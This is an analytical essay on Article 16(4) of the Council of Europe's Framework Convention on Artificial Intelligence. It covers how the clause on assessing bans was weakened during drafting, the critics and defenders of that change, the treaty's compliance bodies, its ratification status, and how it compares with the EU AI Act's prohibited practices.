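In June 2023, the headline of Euractiv's *EU’s AI ambitions at risk* (2023) reported that the US was pushing to water down the treaty. The list had been removed five months earlier, so this report cannot explain its removal. American pressure is a more plausible explanation for the change from "mechanisms" to "assess the need", which came after the report, but this is still a guess. Other governments also had reasons to prefer a lighter duty, as Switzerland's request for leeway shows.

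The published drafts do not record which delegation proposed the words "assess the need", or what the others received in return for accepting them. Secrecy makes this hard to establish. The zero draft and the compilation of comments were both restricted documents, and Statewatch, which published them, reported that civil society organisations had been excluded from the drafting at the request of the United States.

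## What the adopted clause requires and what has been done with it since 2024

Article 16(4) is one sentence long. Paragraphs 111 and 112 of the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report explain how the drafters expected parties to use the article. Several conditions that readers may mistake for part of the clause appear only in those paragraphs.

| Point | Article 16(4) | Explanatory Report |
|---|---|---|
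| The party must assess the need for a moratorium, ban or other measure | Yes: "shall assess" | Repeats the duty |
| The party decides which uses are incompatible | Yes: "where it considers" | States this outright |
| The party chooses the response | Implied by "or other appropriate measures" | States this outright |
| Moratoria and bans are only for unacceptable risks | No | Parties "should" keep to this |
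| The party looks first for ways to mitigate the risk | No | Optional: its considerations "may include" this |
| Procedures exist for reviewing the measure | No | Parties "should" have them |
| The public has a say | No, but Article 19 covers consultation in general | Notes that consultation is important |

A review could extend a ban as well as lift it, since the commentary also mentions the discovery of "new unacceptable practices". The treaty itself gives some support to public consultation, because Article 19 requires parties to seek to ensure that important questions about AI receive public discussion "as appropriate". A government that decided the future of police facial recognition without consulting anyone could face criticism under Article 19, though it could cite the words "as appropriate" in its defence.

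The treaty's test of "incompatible" uses and the commentary's test of "unacceptable risk" do not obviously match. Stoyanova criticises Article 16 for switching between risks, adverse impacts and incompatibility without explaining how they relate. Incompatibility seems to be a final judgment rather than a matter of degree like risk, so it is unclear what a government would still have to assess after finding a use incompatible.

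Some uses of AI are incompatible with human rights only because of how an authority currently runs them. Suppose a benefits agency selects people for fraud investigations using software that no law authorises and no claimant can challenge. A new law and a right of appeal might fix this, and these would be "other appropriate measures". If the agency instead used software to find members of a religious minority and refuse them housing, no safeguard would help, because the purpose is unlawful. An assessment under Article 16(4) can distinguish between these two cases.

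### When the duty arises and what would breach it

The duty to assess arises only once a party considers a use incompatible, which gives governments a reason not to reach that view about their own practices. A ministry that called its own surveillance system incompatible with human rights would come close to admitting a violation, and the people it had watched could quote the statement in court. Governments will probably find it easier to apply the clause to uses they do not want to adopt, or to uses by private companies.

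However, a party cannot ignore the risks of AI. Article 16(1) requires measures to identify and assess them, and states must perform treaties in good faith. If officials had strong evidence of serious harm and declined to form an opinion, the better complaint would be that the state had breached paragraph 1 rather than paragraph 4.

The Convention also leaves unclear whose opinion counts as the party's. Suppose a constitutional court rules that a predictive policing system violates basic rights, while the interior minister still defends it. International law treats the acts of courts and parliaments as acts of the state, a rule that Stoyanova uses to explain which public bodies the Convention covers. By the same reasoning, the court's ruling could trigger the duty to assess against the minister's wishes.

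The clearest breach would be for a government to make a public finding of incompatibility and then carry out no assessment. An assessment written after the government had decided to continue the use, whatever the evidence showed, would probably breach the duty of good faith. But the clause sets no deadline, prescribes no form and does not require publication, so outsiders might struggle to prove either breach.

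A party that makes a genuine assessment and then does nothing complies with the clause, but the drafters evidently expected some response to an incompatible use. The Explanatory Report presents the choice as one between a moratorium or ban and "another appropriate measure", and warns that without any such measure these uses could pose "excessive risks".

### Existing duties to stop a harmful use

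A state that finds that its own use of AI violates human rights must normally end the violation, whatever Article 16(4) requires. Article 4 of the Convention obliges each party to have measures that ensure AI activities are consistent with its human rights obligations. Article 21 adds that nothing in the Convention limits those obligations. A government therefore could not defend a continuing violation by saying it was still assessing the need for a ban.

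Courts can enforce human rights law against AI-like systems without any treaty on AI. In 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled against SyRI, a Dutch government system that combined personal data to flag possible welfare fraud, because the legislation behind it violated the right to private life. Stoyanova cites the case as an example of a pioneering decision by a national court. She notes that, when she wrote, the European Court of Human Rights had not decided a case about harm from AI as such. Its closest judgments concerned mass surveillance and facial recognition.

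A state's duties regarding private companies are less clear. According to the Explanatory Report, the duty to protect human rights is an "obligation of result", which suggests that a state fails whenever the harm occurs. Stoyanova finds this confusing, because human rights law does not hold states responsible for every harm they might have prevented. Courts also ask whether the authorities knew or should have known of the danger, whether they could have reduced it, and whether it was reasonable to expect them to act. So a state may have to stop its police from using a program but not have to ban a similar product sold by a private firm. In the second case, an assessment under Article 16(4) could be useful evidence, because it would record what the government knew and which options it considered.

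Article 16(4) adds more where a use damages democracy without clearly violating anyone's rights. A lobbying firm might, for example, flood public consultations with AI-written comments from thousands of fake citizen accounts. An individual victim may be hard to find, and Article 5 of the Convention requires only measures that "seek to" protect democratic processes. If a party has chosen to apply the Convention's obligations to private actors and considers this practice incompatible with the functioning of democracy, it must at least assess whether to prohibit it.

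### The case that the clause is too weak

The most direct criticism comes from *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Ævarsdóttir, 2024), a report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, whose members come from national parliaments. Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic member who had followed the negotiations for the Assembly, wrote that the clause "leaves too much leeway" to the parties, because they had only to assess the need for a moratorium or ban, and each would decide for itself which uses were incompatible. She also regretted that the commentary gave no objective criteria and no examples of prohibited uses.

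Her report collects similar complaints from the last weeks of the negotiations and just after. The EDPS objected to the lack of "red lines" even though its representatives had sat in the EU's delegation. Amnesty International wanted the treaty to rule out specific practices, including public facial recognition and predictive policing. The Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights made a more modest request for clear criteria for identifying and banning unacceptable risks in all the parties. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions likewise said the lack of clear criteria for bans undermined accountability.

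Common criteria would have required a smaller concession from governments than a list of bans, because each government could have kept the final decision while explaining it in the same terms as the others. CAHAI had recommended such criteria in 2021. Their absence is harder to justify by the treaty's need to suit different legal systems, because the criteria could have been general, such as the severity of the harm and whether it is reversible. The Explanatory Report already recommends both for ordinary risk management under the same article.

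The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe took up Ævarsdóttir's proposal. In its opinion, *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), it welcomed the treaty but asked for a new Article 16(4), which would have required each party to take the measures needed "to put in place mechanisms for a moratorium, a ban or limitations" for uses "considered incompatible" with the three values. The vote on 18 April was 66 to 0, according to *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI*.

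The amendment would largely have restored the wording of the July and December 2023 drafts. It would also have replaced "other appropriate measures" with "limitations", making it harder for a government to respond with voluntary guidance alone. Ævarsdóttir thought the amendment implied that states should ban, suspend or limit any practice that domestic authorities or the parties collectively considered incompatible. That reading goes beyond the proposed text, because a state can have a mechanism for imposing bans and never use it, and the amendment did not specify who would judge a use incompatible.

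The Committee of Ministers did not accept the change. The clause it adopted in May is almost word for word the one in its *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), which it had sent to the Assembly in March. Ævarsdóttir had already judged it unrealistic to reopen the compromise on private companies, and governments that had just settled the whole text had little reason to renegotiate the clause on bans either.

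### Stoyanova's defence of a treaty without risk categories

Stoyanova argues that a treaty without risk categories does not necessarily impose weaker obligations than a law with them. She points to the EU AI Act, where much of the regulation applies only to "high-risk" systems. The Act lists sensitive areas such as asylum, but under Article 6(3) a system used in one of these areas can still be classed as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm. A system may qualify for this exception if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human decision.

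For example, the supplier of software that summarises asylum interviews could call the summaries mere preparation, although an official who reads only the summary may reject a claim because of what it leaves out. Stoyanova points out that the Act does not explain how to measure the significance of a risk or how direct the causal link between a system and the risk must be. The Convention's general obligations apply to every AI system within its scope, without this initial sorting.

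This is a good reason not to assume that categories guarantee protection, but it is a weak defence of Article 16(4). Stoyanova acknowledges that her comparison leaves out the practices prohibited by Article 5 of the AI Act. A company can argue that its asylum software is not high-risk and so avoid the Act's detailed requirements. If the Act prohibits a practice, the company must show that the practice falls outside the definition or within an exception. Under Article 16(4), a company faces no prohibition unless a government decides to create one. The Convention's flexibility does have one advantage, because a government can apply the clause to a new practice without waiting for anyone to amend a list.

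Stoyanova describes the duty to assess the need for bans as procedural. She also concludes from the published drafts that the negotiators lowered the overall level of protection. Part of this loss concerned enforcement. After the chair had removed the zero draft's procedures for bans, the July 2023 draft replaced national supervisory "authorities" with the looser "oversight mechanisms", and by December the reference to supervision was also gone. Her defence of general obligations is therefore compatible with the critics' complaint that the duty to assess became weaker.

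### Who would check compliance

The Convention has no court. Under Article 29, parties that disagree about its meaning must seek a settlement by negotiation or another peaceful means of their choice. A person could not ask the European Court of Human Rights to enforce Article 16(4) directly, but Stoyanova notes that the Court often draws on other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights. A state's failure to assess a dangerous system might therefore strengthen a privacy claim against it.

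The main international body will be the Conference of the Parties, made up of the parties' representatives. It can recommend how to interpret and apply the treaty. Its recommendations will not be binding, but according to the Explanatory Report, parties should take them into account in good faith. The Conference could, for example, agree on what "incompatible" means or list uses that every party should assess. Ævarsdóttir suggested that it give examples of prohibited uses, which would supply some of what the drafters left out.

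Article 24 requires each party to report to the Conference within two years of becoming a party, and periodically after that, on how it applies the Convention to public authorities and addresses the risks from private actors. These reports should cover Article 16(4), but the treaty does not expressly require a party to list the uses it has assessed or explain why it rejected a ban. The Conference will decide the format of the reports under its own rules of procedure, which it must adopt by consensus within a year of the Convention's entry into force. A single government that maintained its objection could delay those rules and, as a result, any demanding questionnaire adopted under them.

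Jan Kleijssen, a former Council of Europe director quoted by Ævarsdóttir, thought the agreed text fell short of what CAHAI's work had led people to expect. He still believed the Conference could improve matters, because similar committees had helped turn the organisation's data protection and cybercrime treaties into global standards. The comparison is encouraging but incomplete, because both of those treaties contain more specific obligations for a committee to work with.

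Article 26 requires each country to have one or more independent and impartial mechanisms with the powers and resources to oversee compliance. The Explanatory Report allows a country to give the job to existing institutions, such as a data protection authority, or to a body inside government if it has enough distance from the officials it oversees. The Assembly wanted the treaty to guarantee these bodies the power to investigate and act on complaints, and Ævarsdóttir wanted governments to consult them about possible bans. The adopted article requires neither. Article 14 requires that people whose rights an AI system has violated have a way to complain, but the Convention does not entitle them to demand an assessment under Article 16(4).

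### Signatures and ratification

None of these mechanisms is operating yet, because the Convention has not entered into force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database showed 21 signatories and one ratification. The EU ratified on 15 May, at a meeting of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău, and Albania became the twenty-first signatory a month later (Council of Europe, 2026). The EU's ratification counts only towards the total of five, because the EU is not a member state.

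Of the other 20 signatories, 15 are Council of Europe member states: Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The remaining five are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. No EU country has signed separately, which fits the Commission's view that the EU should join on behalf of all its members. The three necessary ratifications will therefore probably come from countries such as Norway, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. More than two years after the treaty opened for signature, none of the 15 had ratified it.

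Article 16(4) should not be an obstacle for states, because they could comply with it without passing a new law. The clause requires an assessment, which a government could assign to a ministry or an existing regulator. Parliament would probably need to act only if the assessment led to a ban that existing law did not authorise.

### The EU's prohibitions under the AI Act

The EU plans to implement the Convention through the AI Act and other existing EU law. In its 2025 proposal to ratify, the European Commission described the Act as fully consistent with the Convention and mentioned the Act's "relevant prohibitions", but did not propose a separate procedure for assessments under Article 16(4).

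Article 112 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to assess once a year whether the list of prohibited practices needs amending, and to report its findings to the European Parliament and the Council. This duty is similar to the one in Article 16(4) but firmer, because it has a timetable and applies even if nobody has yet declared a practice incompatible with human rights.

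The prohibitions themselves cover much of the same ground as the zero draft, but the boundaries differ:

| Practice | Zero draft, Article 14 (2022) | AI Act, Article 5 (as adopted in 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric identification | Banned for all public authorities | Banned for law enforcement in real time, at a distance and in public spaces, with exceptions such as searches for abducted people |
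| Biometric categorisation | Banned for public authorities | Banned for public and private users if it infers traits such as race, political opinions or sexual orientation, with an exception for some police work |
| Emotion recognition | Banned for public authorities | Banned in workplaces and education, public or private, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Social scoring | Harmful scoring for access to essential services banned, public or private | Harmful scoring banned more generally, public or private |
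| Other practices | A vague class of undemocratic uses by public authorities | Named practices, including harmful manipulation, predicting crimes from profiling alone and untargeted scraping of facial images |

The AI Act is broader than the zero draft on social scoring and on private companies, and its named practices are easier to apply than the draft's vague third prohibition. The zero draft was much stricter with the state. The two texts are nearly opposite on emotion recognition. Article 5 of the Act bans employers from using it on staff, except for medical or safety reasons, but does not ban police from using it on suspects, which the Act treats as high-risk. Once the Convention is in force, Article 16(4) will require the EU to reconsider that choice only if the EU itself considers the police use incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
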